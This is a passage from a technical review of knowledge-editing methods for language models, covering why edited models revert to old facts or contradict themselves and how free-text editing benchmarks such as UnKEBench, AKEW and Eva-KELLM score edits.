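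Holmov and colleagues conclude that the edit suppresses the old fact without erasing it. They argue that the edited layer produces such a strong signal that later layers attend mostly to it, and the old fact no longer affects the output. On GPT-2 XL, ROME gave the new answers an average probability of 0.87, whereas the unedited model had given the original answers only 0.05. This would also explain how a context can bring the old fact back, since the old answer would return whenever something weakened the signal at the subject's position, as the added texts did for Xie and colleagues.

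*The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) recovers old facts without changing the weights, by learning a reusable addition to the prompt. An addition made of learned vectors recovered 80 per cent of the held-out facts, and one made of ordinary text recovered 49 per cent. Because both this method and the mask search for whatever brings the old fact back, they show that most old facts can return, but not that an ordinary paragraph makes them return.

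Old facts may survive because they are stored more widely than the edit. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) reports that edited facts are more easily lost during later fine-tuning than facts learned in the original training. It suggests that an edit is concentrated in the modified layers, while original knowledge is probably spread across many. This explanation would be doubtful if models still reverted after an edit that left no recoverable trace of the old fact.

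### The edit changes one answer and little else

An edit might teach the model to produce "Rome" after a question about the tower's location without affecting anything else the model does with that fact. Gu and colleagues call this surface compliance. To test for it, they have the model answer a question freely, then give it the same question with its pre-edit answer and the new answer as options, sometimes along with "uncertain". An edit is surface compliance if the model writes the new answer but doesn't choose it from the options. In their illustration, an edited model writes that Superman belongs to the "DC Universe" but then picks its old answer, "New Gods".

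They used 1,000 zsRE questions on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with true answers as the targets, and three editors. AlphaEdit and RLEdit appeared in earlier tests, and UltraEdit is a newer method designed for long runs of edits. Gu and colleagues then edited the same facts twice more. The second round replaced the true answers with false ones, and the third restored the true answers. The percentages were:

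| Editor | Writes the true answer, round 1 | Chooses the true answer, round 1 | Chooses the false answer, round 2 | Chooses the true answer, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 18.1 | 33.7 | – | – |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0 | 79.4 | 56.6 | 56.8 |
| RLEdit | 72.5 | 41.9 | 8.4 | 27.8 |
| UltraEdit | 58.5 | 37.3 | 8.0 | 34.2 |

After the first round, models edited with RLEdit and UltraEdit wrote the true answer far more often than before but chose it only slightly more often. AlphaEdit showed no such gap, so surface compliance depends on the editor.

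AlphaEdit's edits were also fragile when the prompt included a passage that the unedited model had written from memory in support of the old answer. The edited model chose the true answer only 5.9 per cent of the time, compared with 14.0 per cent for the unedited model given the same passage. The models were instructed to use the information provided, so following the passage wasn't wrong in itself. But if the edit had replaced the old answer, the edited model should have chosen the true answer more often than the unedited one. Gu and colleagues infer that editing methods mainly weaken the model's old answer and don't overwrite it precisely.

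They also infer from the third round that conflicting edits leave a residue. With AlphaEdit, restoring the true answers brought the model back to 56.8 per cent, well short of 79.4, and RLEdit ended below the unedited model. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023) had warned that knowledge from an earlier edit may remain when a later one changes the same fact. But by the third round the model had also gone through 2,000 more edits than in the first, and Gu and colleagues themselves found that AlphaEdit damages a model's general abilities as edits accumulate. To separate the effect of conflicting edits from the general damage from repeated editing, the second round could edit 1,000 unrelated facts instead. If the third round still fell short, conflict with the false answers couldn't be the reason.

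Multiple choice is also an imperfect test of what a model "believes". The unedited model chose the true answer to a third of the questions after first writing a different answer, so written and chosen answers can differ without any edit. Picking a letter is also a different task from writing an answer, and an edit may fail to carry over to it for reasons that have little to do with belief.

*From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate experiment in which the researchers started an unedited model's reply with "The answer is" and the new answer, then let it continue. The reply therefore stated the new fact even though the model's knowledge was unchanged. They used a judging model to identify self-refutation, where a reply asserts the new fact, explicitly denies it and doesn't come back to it. In some prompts, they asked for step-by-step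 reasoning. In others, they offered both answers as options and told the model to describe the subject before choosing. Across these prompts, the unedited Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refuted itself on up to 95.6 per cent of the facts.

Li, Zhang and colleagues ran this test to find out whether editing damage causes the contradictions, and it shows that an undamaged model can produce them too. When the same model was actually edited with false facts from MQuAKE, the self-refutation rate was 29.4 per cent for MEMIT and 30.8 per cent for AlphaEdit, counting only edits whose new fact the model had asserted. If these editors changed only the first few words of the answer, their rates should be close to 95.6 per cent. They seem to weaken the old fact as well, which agrees with the evidence for suppression. WISE, at 74.5 per cent, comes much closer to changing only those first words.

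### The surrounding facts still point to the old answer

After an edit that changes the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome, the model still associates the tower with the Seine, the Champ de Mars and the Paris world's fair of 1889. A short query about its location mentions none of these, but an article probably mentions several. In the model's training data, text about a tower beside the Seine usually continues with Paris, so every such detail makes "Paris" more likely. The article may then place the tower in Rome at first and in Paris later. If this explanation is right, contradictions should become more likely as the text mentions more related facts.

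Ma and colleagues argue that a model can reach the old fact through many others, because facts in the weights are not independent. They base this on their conversations with edited models, including one in which the model recalled Richard Dawkins's profession and then went back to saying that Stephen King wrote *Misery*. Holmov and colleagues connect the suppression of old facts with the known failure of ROME and MEMIT to change related ones. Both groups infer the link between unchanged related facts and reversion. Ma and colleagues observed reversion after related topics came up, but did not change the related facts to see whether the reversion stopped.

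Li, Zhang and colleagues come closest to such an intervention. For each edit, they had a language model write a short news article with an invented reason for the change. An article might report, for instance, that the Eiffel Tower was dismantled and moved to Rome under a diplomatic agreement. With the article in the prompt, self-refutation in the forced-answer test fell from 95.6 to 6.6 per cent. But this doesn't isolate the effect of the reason, because the article also states the new fact and declares the old one obsolete.

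Their training experiment is more informative. Their editor, CODE, first trains a model on reasoning generated with access to the article. The model then writes answers without the article, and further training brings its token probabilities closer to those of the original model when given the article. When the researchers kept this method but removed the causal story, self-refutation rose from 5.8 to 54.4 per cent on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 6.5 to 22.7 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

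The story leaves the surrounding facts unchanged, such as the Seine and the Champ de Mars being in Paris, but gives the model a reason why the tower is no longer beside them. This reduces contradiction, which supports the view that conflict with other knowledge is a cause. A direct test would edit only the target fact in one copy of a model and the target plus its closest related facts in another, then compare articles written by both. If the second copy returned to the old fact just as often, conflict with those related facts could not be the main problem.

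Edits based on real changes also led to less self-refutation than false edits. With AlphaEdit on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the rate was 5.4 per cent for real changes and 29.4 per cent for false edits. This difference is expected, because true facts should conflict less with related facts. But the models had probably learned many of these updates before the edit, which would also lower the rate.

### The editor never trains the model on its own text

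Most editors train the model with teacher forcing, where it predicts each word from the correct preceding text, but in use it continues from its own output. In *EtCon*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that this mismatch can leave a fact stored in the weights but missing from the model's answers. Their editor, also called EtCon, therefore adds a second stage that trains the model on its own answers.

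In the first stage, the original model writes a chain of reasoning for the question, and the researchers replace its final answer with the new one. They then train the feed-forward weights of five layers on this text. For the $t$-th token $y_t$, let $r_t$ be its probability divided by its probability before the current edit:

$$r_t = \frac{P_{\theta}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{P_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(r_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\big)\big].$$

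The clip function keeps $r_t$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.6$, training stops raising a token's probability once it reaches 1.6 times its previous value. This limits side effects but also weakens the edit.

The second stage, consolidation, uses reinforcement learning. The model writes eight answers to each question, and each receives a reward

$$R = 0.7\,R_{\text{accuracy}} + 0.05\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.15\,R_{\text{cleanliness}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{consistency}},$$

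where every component is 0 or 1. Accuracy means that the final answer matches the target, cleanliness that there is no extraneous material, and consistency that the reasoning agrees with itself and with the answer. Training makes answers above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

Li, Wang and colleagues made 1,000 successive edits, told the models to reason step by step, let them stop naturally and had GPT-4.1 grade the full output. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, EtCon's edits succeeded 73.5 per cent of the time on zsRE, compared with 18.7 per cent for AlphaEdit, the best competing editor. The gap was much smaller on CounterFact, where EtCon scored 67.1 per cent and AlphaEdit 61.0 per cent.

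The second stage also helped other editors. On zsRE with the same model, it raised FT-M's score from 16.6 to 62.9 per cent and AlphaEdit's from 18.7 to 50.4, but the unedited model's only from 2.8 to 5.2. Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that the edit must already have put the knowledge into the weights and that consolidation brings it into use.

The edit may instead have left the new fact only partly stored, making the new answer just common enough for consolidation to strengthen. Consolidation trains on the same questions and rewards the same target answers, so it amounts to a second round of editing. It can only strengthen an answer that the model sometimes writes, because if all eight answers to a question are wrong and earn the same reward, none is above average and the model learns nothing from them. The unedited model almost never writes the new answer, which would explain why consolidation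 barely improves it. EtCon's first stage fits this account, since by itself it succeeds on only 3.3 per cent of CounterFact edits.

A fairer comparison would give the edited model the same amount of extra training on fixed, correct text. If that worked equally well, the mismatch wouldn't be the cause. The CODE experiments partly test this by removing the stage that trains the model on its own answers, though this also reduced the amount of training. Accuracy on individual facts fell from 85.2 to 20.7 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 89.2 to 27.9 per cent on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Self-refutation on Qwen rose only from 5.8 to 11.1 per cent, compared with 54.4 per cent when the stage was kept but the story was removed. Training on self-written text seems to matter a good deal for whether the model uses the new fact, but it doesn't prevent contradiction by itself.

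Without the consistency reward, EtCon's success on CounterFact fell from 67.1 to 51.6 per cent, and some models learned to state the new fact and immediately retract it. In one example, the edit makes the football manager Fernando Santos a citizen of the United States. The model reasons from his birth in Portugal and his work with its national team that he is Portuguese, gives the United States as its final answer, then corrects it to Portugal. Here the model retains the old fact and the related facts that lead to it, and the training has changed little besides the final answer. Even with the complete method, models correctly answer only 24.2 per cent of two-hop questions that depend on an edit, so they still miss most consequences of the new fact.

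### Which explanation fits which failure?

| Explanation | Return to the old fact | Self-contradiction | Longest output in the main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old fact is still in the weights | Fits directly | Fits if the old fact appears after the new one | A short answer |
| The edit changes one answer and little else | Fits when the form of the question changes | Fits between a written answer and a choice | A short answer, then a choice of letter |
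| The surrounding facts point to the old answer | Fits if the old fact survives | Fits within a single passage | An answer of several sentences |
| The editor never trains the model on its own text | Fits only if the old fact survives | Fits, but training on such text doesn't prevent it | A full step-by-step answer |

The best-supported explanation is that the old fact survives the edit, and the other explanations partly depend on this. A mention of the Seine can't bring back "Paris" if the model no longer connects the Eiffel Tower with Paris. And if the old fact were gone, a mismatch between training and use would produce random errors more often than the old answer. But survival alone doesn't determine when the old fact returns. When a model answers "Rome" and then generates reasoning that leads back to Paris, the most plausible trigger is the surrounding facts, and the best evidence for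 this comes from the experiments with causal stories.

Only the self-refutation tests and EtCon's evaluation examine outputs close to a paragraph long, and both score one fact per reply. None of these experiments uses paired articles like those of Rosati and colleagues, who measured contradictions in longer text but did not test their causes. The four explanations also don't easily account for the Guimard articles, where the disputed fact is a family relationship that the edit left alone. That edit used IKE, which changes no weights, so the cause can't be a suppressed fact or a damaged layer. The unedited model may have lacked reliable information about how the two writers were related.

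## How is an edit given as free text, and how is the result scored?

A free-text edit, such as a newspaper report that the Eiffel Tower has moved to Rome, states several facts, and a successful edit should add all of them to the model. The passage doesn't mark the tower as the subject of the edit or provide a single target word, such as "Rome", whose probability the editor can raise and a scorer can check.

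A free-text edit has no marked subject, which is a practical problem for ROME and MEMIT because they read their key vector at the subject's last token. A passage may name a dozen people and places, so someone would first have to decide which one is the subject. In *Everything is Editable*, Deng, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested this dependence by making ordinary triple edits with the key read at the last token of the question instead. ROME's accuracy fell from 77.9 to 44.1 per cent, and from 68.4 to 23.6 per cent on reworded questions. MEMIT's fell from 74.8 to 37.6 per cent, and from 64.3 to 27.1 per cent on reworded questions.

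CounterFact's scoring rule compares the probabilities of the new and old objects. It doesn't work for an edit given as a passage, which has no target word and no old version to compare it with. One alternative is to ask the model the question used for the edit and compare its answer with the whole passage, which tests passage recall. Another is to ask a separate question about each fact in the passage, which tests atomic-fact recall.

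### One record

UnKEBench, the benchmark that Deng and colleagues built, tests both. One of its records contains the following:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Question used for the edit | What is George Rankin's occupation? |
| Reworded question | What does George Rankin do for a living? |
| Target answer | An 85-word passage about Rankin's decade in politics, his two terms on a city council, his election as state representative, the causes he supports and his appearances in the news. It ends by giving his occupation as a political figure |
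| Questions about single facts | How long has he been involved in politics? (Over a decade.) What positions has he held? (City council member and state representative.) What causes has he advocated for? (Environmental protection and social justice.) What is his occupation? (A political figure.) |

The edit succeeds fully only if the model answers the first question, about a man's job, with all 85 words. A model that gives a more natural answer, such as "He is a politician", will get a low score for passage recall. To check for side effects, each record also has questions about unrelated facts and five questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

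### The benchmarks from 2023 to 2026

*Eva-KELLM* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), the earliest of these benchmarks, changed the form of the edit but kept most of the old questions. The researchers had ChatGPT turn false statements from CounterFact into press releases and magazine articles, in the style of outlets such as The Guardian. Each article had to mention the false statement several times. ChatGPT sometimes debunked the statement instead, so the researchers deleted articles containing words such as "misinformation", "mistake" and "sorry", which left 8,882 English and 6,930 Chinese articles.

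Two of Eva-KELLM's four tests use CounterFact's own prompts, one for the edited fact and one for its neighbours. The third has 763 true-or-false questions that need one step of reasoning. For example, after an edit that changes the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, the model should answer "true" to the statement that her mother tongue is the official language of England. In the fourth, the model learns from a Chinese article and answers in English.

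Training on the articles worked poorly. An unedited BLOOM-3B, a small multilingual model, preferred the false answer to the true one in 23.9 per cent of cases. Fine-tuning all its weights raised this to only 54.0 per cent, and the best LoRA variant reached 44.3. No edited model scored above 48 per cent on the reasoning questions, where guessing would give about 50. These low scores partly reflect failures to answer the question. The fully fine-tuned model scored 6.7 per cent because it tended to write more article text instead of judging the statement.

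*DUnE* (Akyürek, Pan and colleagues, 2023) broadened what an edit can contain, although most of its edits are only a sentence long. It counts any sentence that should change a model's output as an edit, including the result of a sum, a scientific principle, or an explanation of why a stereotype is wrong. The dataset has 951 edits, with 6,092 questions about them and 4,037 about things that should stay the same. The news edits come from Wikipedia's accounts of events in 2022. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the scientific and stereotype edits from existing test questions.

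One arithmetic edit in DUnE is 54 × 76 = 4,104, and its test question is how much a shop owner pays for 76 dozen T-shirts at $54 a dozen. The question doesn't include the equation, so the model has to recognise that the edit applies. But because every question has a multiple-choice or short answer, DUnE doesn't test whether the model can write about what it has learned.

*AKEW* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses both false and real edits. For each of 975 facts from CounterFact and 436 from MQuAKE, ChatGPT wrote a short encyclopaedia-style paragraph that presents the false fact as true. Another 1,067 edits are Wikidata facts that had changed since April 2021, with passages taken from the opening sections of Wikipedia articles. These passages are on average more than two and a half times as long as ChatGPT's paragraphs. Each edit still has one fact to test, and MQuAKE's edits add multi-hop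 questions.

Deng and colleagues object that Eva-KELLM expands a single triple into a document, and that AKEW uses text only to edit a fact about an entity. In UnKEBench, the text itself is the target of the edit. Its 1,000 passages come from ConflictQA, a dataset of texts that contradict a language model's existing knowledge, so the model is less likely to have learned their contents in training. ChatGPT wrote the questions, the rewordings, and the short questions about single facts, which have answers limited to 15 tokens. More than 90 per cent of the texts mention over five entities. But the Rankin passage is fairly similar to the documents that Deng and colleagues criticise, because nearly all its details support the single claim that he is a politician.

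Later benchmarks sort their questions by difficulty. *MULFE*, by Wang, Cao and colleagues (2024), uses three levels, from literal memory of the text to deeper understanding and reasoning. They report that edited models behave inconsistently across levels and that the higher levels remain difficult. *EvoEdit* (2025) introduces MRLF-Bench, which tests long sequences of free-text edits at four levels. The model has to fill gaps in the original text, answer reworded questions, answer questions that add specific constraints, and combine several pieces of information. Scoring each level separately can show where learning stops, since a model that fills the gaps but fails the reworded questions has learned little beyond the text's wording.

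EditEverything, which appeared in 2025 with an editor called AnyEdit, extends the edits to formats such as poetry, code and mathematical derivations.

*Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) generates synthetic events grounded in real ones, so no model can have read about them during its original training. The paper reports discarding and regenerating about 27 per cent of the events because they were incoherent, unrealistic or too similar to other events. Its multi-hop questions chain together about three facts on average. Other questions follow an event's consequences through one or more steps of cause and effect.

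### Triples, passages and extracted triples

AKEW provides the most direct evidence that prose is harder to edit with. Wu, Pan and colleagues gave the editing methods the same edit in three forms. For the change of British prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, the first form is the triple (United Kingdom, head of government, Rishi Sunak), the second is a Wikipedia passage about Sunak, and the third is a list of all the triples that ChatGPT could extract from the passage. These lists average about six triples per edit for the false facts and 14 for the real changes.

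Fine-tuning and LoRA trained on the passage as plain text, while IKE placed it in the prompt. ROME and MEMIT need triples, so they couldn't use the passages. Whatever form the edit took, the test asked about the same fact. With GPT-J and one edit at a time, the accuracies in per cent were:

| Editor | False facts (CounterFact): triple | Passage | Extracted triples | Real changes: triple | Passage | Extracted triples |
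|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 98.7 | 2.7 | 21.0 | 5.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| LoRA | 86.0 | 17.9 | 21.2 | 91.5 | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| ROME | 99.6 | – | 16.7 | 99.6 | – | 2.3 |
| MEMIT | 99.5 | – | 16.3 | 99.8 | – | 2.3 |
| IKE | 89.6 | 74.2 | 47.1 | 99.1 | 76.1 | 29.4 |

When an edit is given as a passage, LoRA loses about four-fifths of its accuracy on false facts, and IKE loses less than a fifth. On the newer Mistral 7B, LoRA also loses far more than IKE, falling from 90.9 to 5.9 per cent while IKE falls from 95.2 to 75.3 per cent.

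The drop for fine-tuning may come partly from the passage's wording, as well as from its length and the number of facts in it. Training on a triple teaches the model to complete a sentence very like the test question, whereas the passage doesn't include the question. A useful control would train the model on a one-sentence passage that states only the target fact, in different words. If accuracy stayed low, the change of wording would explain much of the drop.

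Extracting triples lets ROME and MEMIT use information from prose, but their accuracy on false facts is then about 16 per cent, compared with over 99 per cent when they are given the original triple. Wu, Pan and colleagues examined 100 of MEMIT's failures. In 22, the extraction had missed the fact or stated it unclearly. In the other 78, the triples were adequate but the edit failed, and the model gave the old answer in 19 cases and an irrelevant one in 59. For example, the extracted triple correctly gave Paris as the place where Aerosvit Airlines was founded, but the edited model said that the airline was formed in "1992". Better extraction would therefore solve only part of the problem. Edits to several triples about the same subject also seem to interfere with one another.

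For the real changes, ROME and MEMIT drop to about 2 per cent. Wu, Pan and colleagues attribute this to longer passages and more complicated triples. The direction of the triples probably matters too. The question is who heads the government of the United Kingdom, but every extracted triple in the paper's example has Rishi Sunak as its subject. As Meng and colleagues warned, a model stores the two directions of a fact separately, so an edit to what follows "Rishi Sunak has served as" may not change the answer to a question about the United Kingdom. Reversing the relevant triple before the edit would test this.

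IKE performs worse with extracted triples, even though they are in the model's prompt. Wu, Pan and colleagues suggest that having several related triples interferes with retrieval. For instance, IKE might retrieve Sunak's date of birth when the question is about the head of government. A passage keeps these facts together, so the model can find the right one itself.

### Scores based on similar text

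AKEW tests one fact, so it does not have to score a whole passage. UnKEBench has to compare the model's long answer with the target text, and it uses scores developed for translations and summaries.

BLEU measures how many short sequences of words in the model's output also occur in the target:

$$\text{BLEU} = \min\!\big(1,\ e^{\,1-r/c}\big)\,(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}.$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of the output's *n*-word sequences that also occur in the target, $c$ is the number of words in the output, and $r$ is the number in the target. The first factor lowers the score if the output is shorter than the target.

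ROUGE-L looks for the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If it contains $\ell$ words, recall is $\ell/r$, precision is $\ell/c$, and the usual way of combining them gives

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2\ell}{r+c}.$$

Suppose the target is "Since the spring of 2031 the Eiffel Tower has stood in Rome". The edited model writes the same twelve words, except that the last one is "Paris". The longest common subsequence has eleven words, so

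$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2 \times 11}{12+12} = \frac{11}{12} \approx 0.92.$$

For BLEU, only the last sequence of each length is wrong, which gives

$$\text{BLEU} = \left(\frac{11}{12}\cdot\frac{10}{11}\cdot\frac{9}{10}\cdot\frac{8}{9}\right)^{1/4} = \left(\frac{2}{3}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.90.$$

Suppose the user asks where the tower is and the model answers "Rome". The answer is correct, but ROUGE-L is $2/13$, and BLEU is zero because a single word contains no multi-word sequences.

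| Model's answer | ROUGE-L | BLEU | Is the location right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full target sentence | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes |
| The same sentence, ending in "Paris" | 0.92 | 0.90 | No |
| "Rome" | 0.15 | 0.00 | Yes |

Both scores treat all words alike, but whether a fact is right can depend on a single word. In an 85-word passage, one wrong name lowers ROUGE-L by little more than one point out of 100. A score very close to 100 is still good evidence that the facts are right, because almost no words differ. Lower scores are harder to interpret because they may come from false statements, missing details, or correct statements that are worded differently.

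Embedding similarity is meant to give credit for correct paraphrases. A sentence-embedding model converts each text into a vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, as in the TF-IDF score. UnKEBench uses a small model called all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and labels the result "Bert-Score". The established BERTScore metric compares the two texts token by token, so UnKEBench's numbers aren't comparable with BERTScore results from other papers.

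Two texts about the same topic can have similar embedding vectors and still disagree on the facts. One UnKEBench question asks about Charles Strachey's contributions to British politics and law. The target passage says he represented Nottingham in Parliament from 1868 to 1874. The MEMIT-edited model writes a fluent account of a lawyer and reformer, but says he lived from 1796 to 1867, so he would have died the year before the passage says he entered Parliament. Deng and colleagues describe the details that ROME and MEMIT produce here as almost entirely incorrect. MEMIT still averages 75.9 out of 100 for embedding similarity across the benchmark.

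### Scores that check the facts

FActScore began as a check on long generated texts. It breaks a text $y$ into a set $A_y$ of atomic facts, short statements that each make one claim, and calculates the share that a reliable source supports:

$$\text{FActScore}(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbf{1}\big[\,a \text{ is supported by the source}\,\big].$$

UnKEBench keeps the name but reverses the procedure. It takes facts from the edited passage, tests the edited model with a separate question about each, and scores the answers. The original score falls when a text contains false statements, whereas UnKEBench's version falls when the model can't recall facts. A model could get full marks by answering all four questions about Rankin correctly, even if it filled an article about him with invented details.

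Another option is a judging model, which can accept "Rome" and reject the twelve-word sentence that ends in "Paris". Eva-KELLM uses a precursor of this approach for its reasoning questions, in which a classifier decides whether the model's answer agrees with the new fact or the old one. But judging models vary in reliability, as Pohl and colleagues found when they compared two with human raters. For long passages, the instructions also have to specify how many facts an answer may omit before it fails. Separate questions would still be useful, because a single verdict on Rankin's whole biography wouldn't identify the missing facts.

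The checks for side effects also have problems. After full fine-tuning on UnKEBench, Llama-2-7B-chat gave answers that had almost nothing in common with the target passages, with a BLEU of 1.0 out of 100. But its MMLU accuracy fell only from 29.8 to 29.6 per cent. Guessing among four options gives 25 per cent, so the unedited model had little accuracy to lose, and a stable MMLU score here doesn't show that an edit was harmless.

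### A perfect recital with the wrong answers

Deng and colleagues created UnKEBench to test their own editor, UnKE, which retrains one early layer so that the last token of the question triggers the whole passage. They compared it with several other editors that change or add weights, and with two versions of IKE. One version places the passage in the prompt directly before the question. The other adds worked examples, each with its own passage, question and answer. With Llama-2-7B-chat and one edit at a time, the scores out of 100 were:

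| Editor | BLEU | ROUGE-L | Embedding similarity | FActScore (UnKEBench version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 38.7 | 45.1 | 76.5 | 24.4 |
| MEMIT | 35.8 | 41.0 | 75.9 | 26.4 |
| LoRA | 74.8 | 85.1 | 88.1 | 34.5 |
| AdaLoRA | 75.9 | 92.2 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| UnKE | 98.6 | 98.7 | 99.6 | 42.5 |
| In-context, without examples | 34.2 | 39.4 | 86.8 | 94.6 |
| In-context, with examples | 40.1 | 40.3 | 67.4 | 93.1 |

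UnKE reproduces the passages almost word for word but answers fewer than half of the questions about single facts correctly. In-context editing without examples has the lowest BLEU in the table and the highest FActScore. UnKE is therefore much better at reciting a passage, but in-context editing beats it by more than 50 points at answering questions about the passage.

In-context editing probably scores low on BLEU because the prompt doesn't instruct the model to recite the text it is given. If the prompt contains Rankin's biography and a question about his occupation, an answer of a few words is reasonable. BLEU and ROUGE-L penalise such short answers, although most users would prefer them.

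The scores also conflict for editors that change or add weights. AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the size of its add-on matrices during training, scores seven points higher than LoRA on ROUGE-L but nearly seven points lower on FActScore. The gap is wider for RECT, a method related to ROME. Its ROUGE-L is 48.3, slightly higher than ROME's, but its FActScore is only 5.4.

Even UnKE's 42.5 may include answers the model could have given before the edit, since some of the questions are easy to guess from general knowledge or from their wording. Deng and colleagues don't report the same score for the unedited model, which would show how much the edit added.

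### Does in-context editing count?

Deng and colleagues give little weight to IKE's high FActScore. They argue that IKE, by putting the passage in the prompt, turns the task into reading comprehension, which language models are specifically trained to do. They liken this to "cheating" because it doesn't change the model's internal knowledge.

Users arguably care whether an answer is right, not whether the fact is in the weights or the prompt. Akyürek and colleagues define an edit by its effect on the model's outputs, so an edit can be made by changing the weights or by adding text to the prompt. They found that retrieving relevant text could outperform specialised editing techniques, and they write that the results make the distinction between editing and retrieval less clear.

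The objection is reasonable in a study of how weights store knowledge, because a model that reads the answer from its prompt provides no evidence of how they store it. But it is a poor reason to disregard in-context editing when the aim is to keep a system's answers up to date. It also doesn't explain UnKE's result, because UnKE changes the weights and the edited model still fails most of the questions about passages it can recite. The later benchmark UnFine tests this gap directly.

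In-context editing is harder in practice than on UnKEBench, where the prompt always contains the correct passage. A deployed system has to find that passage first. When Wu, Pan and colleagues gave IKE all the edits at once and made it retrieve the relevant one, its accuracy on passages about real changes fell from 76.1 to 62.0 per cent with GPT-J and from 92.3 to 73.2 per cent with Mistral 7B. They also point out that somebody has to keep the stored facts up to date.

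The right passage also doesn't guarantee the right answer. UnKEBench's short questions cover what the passage states, but users may ask about the consequences. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* tested in-context editing on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 42 related questions per edited fact, and the model answered only 17.9 per cent correctly. The paper takes this as a sign of strong conflict between the edits and what the model learned in training. However, many of the questions require several steps, and some may be too hard for an 8-billion-parameter model. Similar questions about real, unedited events would provide a baseline.

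### The human check

To test their automatic scores, Deng and colleagues drew 36 outputs at random from the 1,000 that each of five editors had produced. Three annotators with experience of knowledge editing rated the outputs from 1 to 5 for correctness, similarity to the target and coherence. The mean ratings were:

| Quality | Fine-tuning, all layers | Fine-tuning, one layer | ROME | MEMIT | UnKE |
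|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1.06 | 1.17 | 3.39 | 3.25 | 4.78 |
| Similarity | 1.47 | 1.00 | 3.59 | 3.70 | 4.72 |
| Coherence | 1.47 | 1.31 | 3.64 | 3.72 | 4.70 |

Agreement between the annotators was moderate, with a Fleiss' $\kappa$ of 0.57. Like Krippendorff's $\alpha$, this measure corrects for chance agreement. It counts a disagreement between 4 and 5 the same as one between 1 and 5, so it may understate agreement on a five-point scale.

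ROME's correctness rating is surprisingly high, given that Deng and colleagues use its account of Strachey as an example of false details. Raters may have scored answers highly for being broadly right, or Strachey may have been a particularly bad case. Neither explanation suggests that rating a whole text strictly checks each fact in it.

Deng and colleagues then calculated Pearson correlations between the human ratings and the automatic scores. For correctness, the correlation was 0.99 with BLEU, 0.98 with both ROUGE-L and embedding similarity, and 0.97 with FActScore. Counting the scores on both original and reworded questions, only 18 of the 33 correlations are above 0.95 and the lowest is 0.89, although they write that almost all are above 0.95.

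Even the highest correlations are weak evidence because they seem to rest on only five points, the average scores of the five editors; the reported p-values match a sample of that size. The editors fall into three groups, with the fine-tuned models near the bottom of the scale, ROME and MEMIT in the middle, and UnKE at the top. Any score that puts these groups in the right order and spaces them reasonably evenly will correlate strongly with the human ratings, even if it can't distinguish a true passage from a similar false one. Correlations across individual outputs would be a better test.

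The annotators also didn't rate any in-context outputs, where the automatic scores disagree most. Across the five editing methods they rated, BLEU and FActScore correlate at 0.98. Adding in-context editing without examples reduces the correlation to 0.34. The human ratings therefore don't show which score to trust when a model gives a short, correct answer instead of reciting the passage.

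## Which editors can write a whole passage into a model?

Several editors can now make a model recite a passage of 100 words or more almost word for word. One of the simplest, fine-tuning a single weight matrix, does this as well as any other. The editors differ more in how well the model recites the passage when the question is reworded, how much they change the model's other outputs, and what happens when several passages are written in one after another. Most of the evidence comes from researchers testing their own methods, and nearly every method performs best in the paper that introduced it.

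### Why ROME and MEMIT fail on passages

ROME and MEMIT make an edit at the subject's last token. The model reads from left to right, so in "What is George Rankin's occupation?", the vector at that position contains nothing about the word "occupation". When Deng and colleagues moved the edit to the end of the question, ROME's accuracy on triples fell from 77.9 to 44.1 per cent, so moving the edit isn't enough by itself.

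The length of the target also matters. MEMIT looks for one vector that makes the new answer likely. That vector has to influence one word if the answer is "Rome", but perhaps a hundred if it is a passage. In *AnyEdit*, Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2025) cut target texts to different lengths and used MEMIT to edit them into Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They also perturbed the input at random and measured how much the target's probability changed. With longer targets, the probability changed less and fewer edits succeeded. MEMIT and AlphaEdit performed much worse once the target exceeded about 30 tokens.

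Jiang and colleagues add that code and mathematical derivations have a much lower probability before the edit than triples do, so the vector has to raise it further. Length may again explain part of this difference, because a long text has a low probability even if each token is likely.

They conclude that editing a single token's vector faces an "efficacy barrier". They state formally that an edit can succeed only if some vector makes the target the most probable output, but they don't specify the length beyond which no such vector exists. UnKE, the editor of Deng and colleagues, also uses one vector per passage, yet models edited with it recite the passages almost perfectly on UnKEBench. The barrier must therefore lie well above the 30 tokens at which MEMIT begins to have problems.

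Deng and colleagues blame the assumption that facts are stored in particular layers. They moved MEMIT's five-layer window to different depths and found that its scores hardly changed, for triples or for passages. They infer from this that knowledge is spread across the network. But an edit can override a fact from a layer that doesn't store it, so the experiment shows only that the choice of layers makes little difference to MEMIT's scores.

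### UnKE: one vector for the whole passage

UnKE divides the network after layer 7 and makes the edit in two stages. Deng and colleagues treat the layers up to that point as a key generator and the remaining layers as a value generator, which turns a key into text.

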